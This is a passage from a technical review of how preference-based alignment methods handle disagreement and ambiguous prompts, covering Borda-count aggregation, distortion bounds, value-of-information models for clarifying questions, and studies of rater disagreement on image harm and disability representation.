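Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank outputs by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent from one output to the next and follow the same distribution for every output, with a mild restriction on its shape. Deviations caused by momentary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions, but those caused by different readings of a prompt do not. In the three-clip example, a listener who values techno-pop 0.4 above average values guitar 0.4 below average, so the deviations are not independent. They also don't follow the same distribution for every clip, because everyone values the mixed clip equally.

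When the conditions fail, a better algorithm may not help. Suppose the mixed clip were worth 0.1 to everyone instead of 0.9. Every listener would make the same choices as before, so the data would be identical, but techno-pop would now have the highest average value. A deterministic method would produce the same ranking in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for every deterministic method that learns from such comparisons, there is a population whose average values it ranks incorrectly, even with unlimited data.

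The example assumes that people always pick what they value more, but real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency carries useful information. Suppose each listener follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula and picks a clip worth 1 over a clip worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. A techno-pop listener will often pick the mixed clip, worth 0.9, over techno-pop, worth 1, while a guitar listener will almost always reject techno-pop. Techno-pop then wins only 37% of its comparisons with the mixed clip. The mixed clip's Borda score rises to 0.62, against 0.49 for techno-pop, so pooling now selects the best clip. Techno-pop scores higher only if listeners choose their favourite over the mixed clip more than seven times in eight. The example shows that pooling can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

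### Reasons to misreport

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. In the earlier example where listeners always choose consistently, suppose those who mean guitar know that techno-pop is about to win. If they all claim to prefer the mixed clip to the guitar clip, the mixed clip's Borda score rises from 0.5 to 0.633, which beats techno-pop's 0.567. They then get a clip worth 0.9 to them instead of one worth nothing. The techno-pop listeners could respond by claiming to prefer guitar to the mixed clip, which would cut the mixed clip's score to 0.433 and make techno-pop win again.

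The first lie happens to improve the average outcome, from 0.6 to 0.9. A developer who relies on pooled feedback cannot tell an honest ranking from a tactical one. The risk is probably small with paid raters, who have little stake in the result and don't know how others are voting. It seems more serious when feedback comes from users who care what the system will produce, especially if they can coordinate.

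Protecting against misreporting can lower the average value people get. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. For the three clips, this would produce techno-pop 60% of the time and guitar 40%. The average value would be only 0.52, and the system would never play the mixed clip.

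### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average value such methods can lose. They divide the best average value a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's preferences by the average value a method achieves. For consistent listeners in the three-clip example, this ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

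In their model, values run from 0 to 1 and each person chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula. A number *s*, the same for everyone, says how sharply choices respond to differences in value, so that a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))</sup>). (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, the letter used here for the penalty.) If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

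$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

For people who choose an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 in 99% of cases, *s* is about 4.6 and *D*(*s*) is about 2.34.

To see where this limit comes from, suppose a system has one guitar clip and a great many techno-pop clips. About 19% of listeners value the guitar clip at 1 and every techno-pop clip at 0. The other 81% value the guitar clip at 0 and every techno-pop clip at 0.1. With *s* = 4.6, the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, and every comparison comes out 50/50. No method that uses only one comparison per person can tell which clip differs from the rest, even though the guitar clip has an average value of about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

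The methods differ in how close they come to this limit.

| Method | If the model may produce any output | If the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least *D*(*s*) | At least *D*(*s*) |
| Nash learning from human feedback | *D*(*s*) | *D*(*s*) |
| RLHF | At most *D*(*s*)², and at least about *s* when *s* is large | Can grow exponentially with *s*, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

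At *s* = 4.6, the upper limit for unconstrained RLHF is about 5.5. Nash learning from human feedback does better because it finds a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a single score to everyone. The 23 jurors in the wedding example, whose majorities formed a circle, would get the sari 64% of the time, the church 27% and the registry office 9%. But Nash learning cannot recover information that is missing from the data. If the workout listeners always choose consistently, it selects techno-pop, just as RLHF does.

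RLHF's exponential result depends on a mismatch between the outputs that raters compare and those the model may produce. If raters nearly always compare clips *a* and *b* with a third clip, *c*, which the model is then barely allowed to produce, the scores will mostly reflect how *a* and *b* do against *c*. A tiny minority who love *b* can lift its score above *a*'s, even though *a* has a much higher average value, and RLHF will then choose *b*. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the pairs come from the original model, which is a common way to collect them. RLHF's worst case in ordinary use could therefore be much better than the one in the table.

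Knowing something about the user can help too. Suppose half of the listeners value only techno-pop and half only guitar. Any fixed mix has an average value of 0.5, but a system that knows which half a listener belongs to can reach 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the limit *D*(*s*) for every user group in a list at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite output that the system is free to produce, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The improvement depends on groups that predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the old limit returns when the available information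 reveals nothing about preferences, so grouping listeners by age would help little if techno-pop and guitar listeners were spread evenly across the age groups.

### Training directly on comparisons

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known way to do this. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO still follows the Borda count. With enough data, the higher an output's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the original model.

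Their version of the result allows some outputs to appear in the comparisons more often than others. In one example, one type of user values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. But if the third response's share of the comparison data rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from favouring the second response to favouring the first, although nobody's preferences have changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on how developers sample the data.

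Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with realistic preferences, estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. These calculations use survey answers rather than trained models, but they suggest the effect isn't limited to invented numbers.

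They also show that pooling can choose a poor compromise. Suppose one type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0, while a second type has the opposite preferences. A third type values only the medium summary, at 1. Long and short summaries both have a higher average value than medium ones, but DPO favours the medium one. Pooling rejected a good compromise in the three-clip example and selects a weak one here, both times giving too little weight to how strongly people feel.

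As a remedy, Shirali and colleagues propose maximising the average reward across types of user. They prove that a developer cannot determine this average from anonymous comparisons, even when each person's choices are noisy. They also show that if the data record which pairs of judgements came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO for it.

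Collecting a judgement from every type of user on every pair allows a method that is exact in the limit of large data. Suppose there are two equally common types. One prefers the mixed clip to the guitar clip by 9 to 1, and the other prefers the guitar clip by 3 to 2. When the two agree, they agree on the mixed clip 6 times as often as on the guitar clip, because the odds multiply: 9 × 2/3 = 6. In general, with rewards *r<sub>u</sub>* for each type *u*,

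$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } a)}{P(\text{all prefer } b)} = e^{\sum_u \left(r_u(a)-r_u(b)\right)}$$

so the unanimous cases reveal the sum of the reward differences, and therefore the average. The drawback is that the method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for direct methods of this kind when there are more than three types. If anyone disagrees, a loss that leads to the right answer cannot use the comparison. For prompts with several readings, that could mean throwing away most of the data. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which keeps the data but requires more training and storage.

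There is also a theoretical reason to use an average. People's choices depend only on the gaps between their rewards, so comparisons cannot show whether one person's rewards are all ten points higher than another's, and therefore cannot show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues show that comparisons can support only averages or other weighted sums. Formulas that give priority to whoever fares worst need additional information, such as ratings on a common scale.

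### Detecting disagreement

A developer who has only pooled comparisons can at least try to find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output. When a rater prefers *a* to *b*, the loss is

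$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If an output wins some comparisons that it should lose and loses some that it should win, the model can reduce the loss by giving it a larger σ. Another version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed list of scores, so it can represent an output that people either love or hate.

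To summarise disagreement across a dataset, they calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between outputs:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within each output}}$$

An *r*² near 1 means that the visible text accounts for nearly all the variation, and a lower value suggests hidden context. They tested this on pairs of chatbot responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which question the raters had answered. The version with means and standard deviations gave an *r*² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. The version with a fixed list of scores showed the same pattern with lower figures of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

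This is good evidence that the method responds to a mixture of aims. It is less useful as an absolute measure, because a value of 0.53 corresponded to a mixture in one version and a single aim in the other. A developer would need something to compare a value with.

Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods cannot reliably recover the variance of people's preferences from anonymous comparisons. Distributional preference learning gets around this with assumptions, including that the scores of two outputs vary independently, which is untrue when listeners who love one clip hate the other. With only the three workout clips to learn from, the first version could reproduce the 60% win rates almost perfectly by attributing nearly all the disagreement to techno-pop, or equally well by attributing it to guitar. Larger datasets constrain the answer more, but a wide range of scores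 is still better treated as a reason to look more closely than as a measurement of disagreement.

Developers can use the ranges to avoid contested outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses by the bottom 1% of the range instead of the mean, and tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The version with a fixed list of scores did so 13% of the time when used in this cautious way, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

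If the method recovered the correct ranges for the workout clips, the same cautious approach would lead it to select the mixed clip, which has no bad outcomes. But many prompts have no such compromise, and a system that avoids every contested option would never play guitar to the people who asked for it. The ranges could show that guitar is worth 1 to some listeners and 0 to others, but not which kind of listener typed the prompt.

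## What mathematics says about when to guess and when to ask

A single question could settle whether a listener means guitar or techno-pop, but answering it takes effort, and many users would have been happy with the default. Decision theory compares the two through the value of information, an idea that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. The value of a question is the best result the system can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best result it can expect now, minus the user's effort:

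$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;-\; c$$

Here *q* is the question, *y* is a possible answer, and *P*(*y* | *q*) is the probability of getting it. *U*(*a*) is what output *a* is worth to this user. That value is unknown, so the system averages it, written 𝔼, over everything the user might have meant. The "max" means it picks the output with the highest average. The last term, *c*, is the effort of answering.

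Suppose 70% of listeners mean techno-pop and 30% mean guitar, and the right clip is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Playing techno-pop straight away is worth 0.7 on average. If the system asks first, it always plays the right clip, which is worth 1. The question therefore adds 0.3, and the system should ask if the burden of answering is less than that on the same scale. Asking is less useful when there is a good compromise. If the system also has a mixed clip that is worth 0.9 to everybody, the question adds only 0.1.

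An answer that wouldn't change the output has no value, even if it reveals a lot about the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a question has no positive value unless some answer could change what the system believes, what it has permission to do, or what its later actions are worth. The value of asking also depends on the stakes, but many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, so they treat a doodle and a printed wedding invitation alike. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with guessing games in which correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 point and correctly guessing a medical diagnosis was worth 10.

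Their method uses a language model to estimate each term. The model assigns probabilities to the possible intentions, predicts how a user with each intention would answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, and works out how each possible answer would change those probabilities. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered four kinds of task and several penalties for asking a question. M R and colleagues start from a similar formula to train an assistant that asks about images.

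### Two groups with opposite tastes

The formula says nothing about who benefits from a question. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a deliberately simple model. A prompt leaves *n* yes-or-no details open, and users come from two groups with opposite tastes on all of them. Individuals also vary, so each taste flips with probability *p*, independently of the others. The system knows the size of the groups and the value of *p*, but not which group a user belongs to. It may ask about *k* of the details and must guess the rest. If it makes *B* wrong guesses, the user's utility is

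$$U = n - k - B$$

so answering a question costs as much as getting one detail wrong.

The system cannot simply ask users which group they are in. According to Park and colleagues, the groups may have no clear names, or users may prefer not to say, for instance when the groups differ by wealth. But the system can infer the group from an answer about one detail. If someone who types "a wedding" says that the bride should wear white, the system can probably guess which flowers and building they have in mind.

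In one example, there are ten open details, *p* = 0.1, and one group means a church wedding and the other a Hindu wedding. The averages that follow and the other ten-detail figures below are calculated from the model.

| Questions asked | Average utility, equal groups | Average utility, 90% church and 10% Hindu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

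When the groups are equal, guessing without asking gets half the details wrong. One answer identifies the correct group 90% of the time. A guess about another detail is then right 82% of the time, because either the group is right and the user's taste is typical of their group (0.9 × 0.9), or the group is wrong and the user's taste is untypical (0.1 × 0.1). The nine remaining guesses produce 1.62 mistakes on average, so utility is 10 − 1 − 1.62, or 7.38. A second question adds almost nothing, because if the two answers disagree, the groups are equally likely again.

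With a 90/10 split between church and Hindu users, drawing a church wedding for everyone gets 82% of the details right. Asking about one detail doesn't improve the guesses about the others, because an answer that fits a Hindu wedding is as likely to come from a church user with an unusual taste (0.9 × 0.1) as from a Hindu user with a typical one (0.1 × 0.9). The question therefore settles only the detail it asks about. That prevents 0.18 of a mistake on average, while the penalty for asking equals one full mistake, so a system that maximises average utility shouldn't ask.

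In this example, asking one question is worthwhile as long as the larger group makes up less than about 80% of users. If the groups are equal in size, it stops being worthwhile once each taste departs from the group's pattern more than a third of the time, because one answer then reveals too little about the user's other tastes. Asking becomes more useful as the list of details grows. With 30 details, a 90/10 split and no individual exceptions, a single question raises average utility from 27 to 29.

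But the average of 8.2 comes from church users getting 9 and Hindu users getting 1. Had the system asked one question and followed the answer, both groups would have got 7.38. Guessing instead raises the average by 0.82 but lowers each Hindu user's score by 6.38. Someone who gives a point for a Hindu user at least 2.3 times the weight of a point for a church user would choose to ask. Pooled feedback can override a minority because the scores follow the Borda count, but here a system with perfect knowledge of the population overrides one to save the majority some effort.

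### Giving weight to the worst-off

Park and colleagues then replace average utility with a measure that gives more weight to users who do badly:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\Big]$$

Here γ has the same effect as α in the earlier formula for combining jurors' scores, so a larger γ gives low utilities more weight. But this measure applies to what each user ends up with.

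One effect is that the system may hedge, mixing details from each kind of wedding instead of drawing a complete church wedding. With equal groups and no questions, a picture with five church details and five Hindu ones gives everybody about 5, while a pure church picture gives half the users 9 and the other half 1. The average is the same. But if 90% of users want a church wedding, the mixed picture lowers the average from 8.2 to 5. Choosing a picture at random can't give a higher average than the best single picture.

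The model probably overstates the value of hedging for images. It counts matching details and ignores whether they belong together, but a couple who wanted a church wedding may find a picture that mixes church and Hindu ceremonies worse than no picture. Hedging works for the workout clips only because listeners happen to like guitar over a techno-pop beat.

The best number of questions also changes, first rising and then falling as γ grows. With 25 details, equal groups and *p* = 0.1, one question gives the highest average. Park and colleagues find that the best number is 4 at γ = 2 and 6 at γ = 5, but only 2 at γ = 10, and it falls to 0 as γ keeps growing. It rises at first because more answers mean fewer users whom the system badly misjudges. The entropy of the outputs, a standard measure of variety, rises and falls with the number of questions, from 1.23 to 2.42 and back to 1.50, because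 a system that learns little about its users has little basis for treating them differently.

The fall occurs because, at the extreme, only users with a utility of zero count as "the worst-off". With ten details and no questions, the system draws one picture, which gets every detail wrong for only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of tastes. With one question, it draws a different picture for each answer, and each picture gets all nine remaining details wrong for one combination. The question therefore doubles the number of combinations with a utility of zero. With equal groups and well-hedged pictures, the chance of a utility of zero rises from about 6 in a million to 12 in a million. Hardly any designer would give up useful questions to avoid that increase, so the moderate values of γ are a better guide.

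Park and colleagues also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. They counted each person's top two types as liked and the other eight as not liked, let the system ask about some of them, and had it fill in the rest with the most likely values. Each question reduced utility by 0.3 instead of 1. Average utility was highest with four questions. The best number of questions rose to 9 at γ = 5 and to all 10 at γ = 10. Because each question reduced utility so little, the best number didn't fall back. Asking all ten left everyone with a utility of 7, whereas in the main model it would leave everyone with 0.

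This supports the claim that the right number of questions depends on how much weight inequality gets, but it is weaker evidence for asking about everything. Each person likes exactly two types, so a system that guessed "likes none of them" would make two mistakes per person and give everyone 8 without asking anything. That beats the 7 from asking all ten questions, at any value of γ. The preference for ten questions therefore seems to depend on how the test fills in the missing answers. Counting matches is also a crude way to measure an output, because this guess would score well but be useless to anyone ordering lunch.

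### Showing several outputs

A system can also produce a church wedding and a Hindu wedding and let the user choose. In the ten-detail example, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Average, equal groups | Church users, 90/10 split | Hindu users, 90/10 split | Average, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: draw a church wedding | 5 | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Hedge: five details of each kind | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
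| Ask one question and follow the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Show both weddings | 9, less the effort of comparing | 9, less the effort of comparing | 9, less the effort of comparing | 9, less the effort of comparing |

Showing both pictures is better than asking if the user minds comparing them less than getting 1.62 details wrong. In the 90/10 case, it is better on average than guessing only if the user minds comparing them less than getting 0.8 details wrong. Showing both can be better than asking because a user who looks at two complete pictures reacts to all ten details at once, while an answer covers one. It also works even if the groups have no names, since people can recognise the wedding they meant without labelling it.

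The pictures in the set have to differ in the right way. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, value a set by the option the user would pick from it. By that standard, showing the options with the highest individual averages is usually a mistake. With a 90/10 split, the two best single pictures are a church wedding and a near-copy with one detail changed. Before subtracting the effort of comparing, that pair is worth 8.38, while the opposite pair is worth 9. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, similarly conclude that recommendations should be varied when people use only a few of the items they see.

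Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the set of outputs that pleases users most is also the best question of the form "which of these do you prefer?", at least when users pick correctly and the system looks only one step ahead. Their proof starts with any set that would make an informative question and replaces each option with the best output for the users who would pick it. The new set is worth at least as much to show as the old one was to ask about. A system can therefore show its best set every time and let the user decide when to stop.

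The approach works less well when tastes don't fall into a few patterns. If all ten details varied independently, with each choice equally likely, the better of two opposite pictures would match only 6.2 details on average, compared with 5 for a single picture. Covering every combination would take 1,024 pictures.

Designers of text question-answering systems have settled on rough rules instead. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) lists two or three readings with a short answer to each, lists about four to eight without answers, and asks an open question when there are more. People's judgements were similar in *AQuA* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about pictures. They almost always agreed on answering directly when the meaning was clear, but could differ over whether three or four candidates called for a list or a question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025)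 concludes that no single format is best for every user and application. These cut-offs may not suit outputs such as music, because hearing eight pieces takes much longer than the few seconds needed to scan a list of text readings.

### Users who would rather not explain

So far the system has decided how much information to collect. Users make a similar decision when they choose how much to write. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a user who weighs the effort of explaining against how far the output misses what they wanted:

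$$\text{loss} = (\text{output} - \text{preference})^2 + \lambda \times \text{information shared}$$

The output is a weighted average of what the user seems to be asking for and what people want on average. The more precisely the user explains what they want, the more weight their message gets. A user who explains nothing gets the population average.

Suppose the preferred tempo for workout music averages 140 beats a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. If tempo is measured in standard deviations and λ is 1, as in Castro and colleagues' illustrations, the formula implies that the 61% of listeners within about 9 beats of the average say nothing and accept 140. Someone who wants 165 explains at some length and gets about 161 on average. The listeners who end up furthest from what they wanted are those near the edge of the silent group, such as a person who wants 148 but gets 140 because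 the mismatch is just small enough to tolerate. People with very unusual tastes may find it easier to do the work without AI.

Each of these choices is sensible for the person who makes it, but Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than people's preferences, and that the gap widens as explaining becomes harder. This is true even though the system has perfect information about the population. The gap can grow over time if developers train the next system on these outputs, because the new system will be trained on a narrower range of preferences, and unusual users will have to explain more to get the same result. If tastes have a limited range and everyone keeps using the AI, the outputs eventually become identical. Easier communication slows this down, and so do users who work without the AI and keep producing unusual material.

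In this model, a system may also end up with the wrong reading while its users appear content. The person who wanted 148 doesn't complain, so a developer who treats acceptance as approval will count them as preferring 140.

### How far the assumptions hold

Some questions are more tiring than others, but these models treat them all alike. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations between users and AI agents. When one conversation contained more questions, they found it more tiring in only 62.5% of answers. When the number of questions was equal, the conversations whose questions weren't worth asking felt more tiring. How tiring a question is seems to depend partly on its value, so the case against asking is stronger for routine questions, and weaker for good ones, than these models suggest.

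The usual rule of stopping when no single question would raise average utility can also make a system stop too early. If each question in the 90/10 wedding example instead subtracts 0.3 from utility, as in the sushi test, one question lowers average utility from 8.2 to 8.08, so a system that looks one question ahead won't ask. Two questions would raise it to 8.42, because two answers that both fit a Hindu wedding are strong enough evidence to change which picture the system generates. M R and colleagues make the general point that a question can be useful because of the questions it leads to.

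The models also assume that people answer correctly. Users seem unlikely to lie when an answer affects only their own picture, whereas a group can gain by misreporting when feedback is pooled. Honest mistakes are more likely. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking a single question in the equal-groups example gives 6.70 instead of 7.38, still well above the 5 from guessing. Similarly, if one user in ten picked the wrong wedding, showing both pictures would be worth 8.2 before the effort of comparing, no more than guessing in the 90/10 case. But that mistake is hard to make when the pictures are very different, and picking the wrong one does little harm when they are nearly equal. Viappiani and Boutilier find that the loss is small when mistakes become less common as the gap in value between options grows.

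A question doesn't help if the user can't answer it, as with the manager who couldn't say what "look into" meant. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists the user's ability to answer as one condition for a useful question. It also finds that language models sometimes ask about an ambiguity that doesn't exist. A model that lacks a fact may produce conflicting answers and then attribute the conflict to ambiguity in the request.

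The assumption that the system knows how common each preference is among its users probably matters most. Suppose 70% of users mean a church wedding but the system believes that 90% do. It won't ask, and average utility will be 6.6 instead of the 7.38 it would have been with one question. Castro and colleagues find that when a system underestimates how varied people are, the loss falls almost entirely on users with uncommon tastes. They also find that if everyone uses the AI, it can be better for the system to assume somewhat more variety than there is.

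Training on pooled feedback, by contrast, tends to make asking look less valuable than it is. In the earlier example, a 60/40 preference for techno-pop led to a system that played it 98% of the time. If a developer took 98% as the share of listeners who want techno-pop, asking "guitar or techno-pop?" would appear to be worth 0.02, when its true value is 0.4.

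## Studies of how far people disagree about the same output

To judge whether a question is worth asking, a system needs an estimate of how much its users differ. Researchers usually get one by showing several people the same output and comparing their judgements. The result depends heavily on who those people are, what the researchers ask them and which outputs they see.

### What an agreement figure measures

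The simplest measure is the share of matching choices. If a share *p* of people prefer one clip to another, two people picked at random will make the same choice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If raters split 60/40 on a pair of outputs, two raters chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Cideron and colleagues report agreement of about 60% among their music raters. That rate would result if raters split 72/28 on every pair, but also if they all agreed on one pair in five and split evenly on the rest.

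Matching choices can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two raters each call 10% of images harmful. Even if they chose those images at random, they would match 82% of the time, mostly because both would say "not harmful". Chance-corrected measures allow for this:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Two such raters who match on 86% of images have a kappa of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

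Neither measure shows why people disagree. They may read the prompt differently, have different tastes, or answer carelessly. Asking the same person again helps to identify carelessness. If two people match on 60% of pairs and each also repeats only 60% of their own choices, noise could account for all the disagreement. If they repeat nearly every choice, their views are stable but different. Repetition doesn't separate differences in taste from differences in interpretation, though, because someone who takes "workout music" to mean guitar will probably do so next week as well. The earlier test of adding a phrase to the prompt separates them better.

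| Main cause of disagreement | Do people repeat their own choices? | Does a more specific prompt raise agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Often not | Hardly |
| Different tastes | Usually | Hardly |
| Different readings | Usually | Yes |

None of the studies of generated outputs below runs both checks on the same group of people, so their figures usually mix the three causes.

### Judgements of harm across 30 groups

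Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE to find out how judgements of harmful images vary between groups. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom by gender (two groups), age (three) and ethnicity (five), which gives 30 combinations, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. They took 23 to 25 people from each combination, which kept large groups from outweighing small ones. After quality checks, 637 raters remained.

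The raters judged 1,000 images together with their prompts. Each person saw about 50 and said, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found the image and how harmful other people would find it. Each image received about 32 ratings. The prompts came from an earlier challenge in which participants tried to get harmful images from harmless-looking words. Some prompts, such as "a group of typical scientists" and "beautiful secretary", did not specify the details that can make an image offensive.

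Overall agreement was 0.24 after correction for chance. That is low, but it is weak evidence of how much people disagree about ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

The groups differed on average. A Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Age made almost no difference, with a probability of 0.503 for the youngest group against the oldest. When raters estimated the harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender. People from different groups seem to agree more about what might offend somebody than about what offends them personally, so the wording of the question changes how much disagreement a developer finds.

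Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
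| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

They conclude that demographic attributes are a crucial proxy for people's viewpoints, but the table supports a weaker claim. Young Black raters had the highest ratio of any group, yet their agreement with each other was only 0.33, and some groups agreed less among themselves than with outsiders. Most of the disagreement is between people of the same gender, age and ethnicity. A system given all three facts about a user would still predict poorly how she would judge a particular image.

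Small average differences can still change which images a developer blocks. Safety teams often average three to five ratings per image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images concerning bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel would probably have passed, or about one in eighteen. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men for each type of harm. Age groups hardly differed on sexual or violent images, though the youngest raters flagged more bias.

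Professional raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that the larger pool found. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the professionals' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the training or the raters' own experience explained the gap.

A cheaper approach would be to have a language model stand in for each group. When a small model was told which group to represent, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with that group's ratings, compared with 0.02 when it was given no group. But the instructions that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the others gave only the numbers, so some of the improvement may come from explaining the scale.

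### Letting a community set the standard

DIVE's raters judged alone, but members of a community can discuss what they want before anyone rates an image. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) follows three disability organisations that did this. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third little people in the United States.

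Each organisation collected 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to appear, and described what mattered in each one. The Kenyan vision organisation began with a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, then consulted more than 50 members on visits to schools and colleges over three months. Its members wanted to see learners with their hands placed correctly on assistive devices, studying alongside sighted classmates and taking part in varied activities. The organisation's representative would rate such a picture highly even if the image generator had drawn the Braille device imperfectly, but a rater looking for technical faults might give it a low rating.

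The researchers used 100 of the descriptions to generate images with three systems, and one representative from each organisation rated the results from 1 to 5. The researchers had first tried pairwise comparisons, but the representatives struggled to say whether a picture that infantilised a disabled person was worse than one that erased the disability. A comparison would have shown which picture was less bad, but not that both were bad.

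They then trained a separate "community scorer" for each organisation by adjusting Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that takes both text and images, to predict the representative's rating. To test the scorers, they wrote 40 new prompts per community and had the same representatives rate 90 to 120 images. The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (same order).

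| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore (fit between image and text) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 (general human preference) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore (fit between image and text) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal without community ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

HPSv2 is the most relevant comparison for pooled feedback because it learned from hundreds of thousands of general preferences, but it was almost useless for the Kenyan short-stature community. Training on a few hundred ratings from the right person produced a statistically significant gain over the untrained version of the same model for all three communities. The trained model's lead over LLaVAScore, the best general scorer, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the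 test was too small to show that the lead is reliable.

The scorers worked better as filters. With a cut-off of 4, they let through 20% to 50% of the images that the representatives considered bad, while the untrained model let through at least 95%. But they also rejected 10% to 31% of the good ones.

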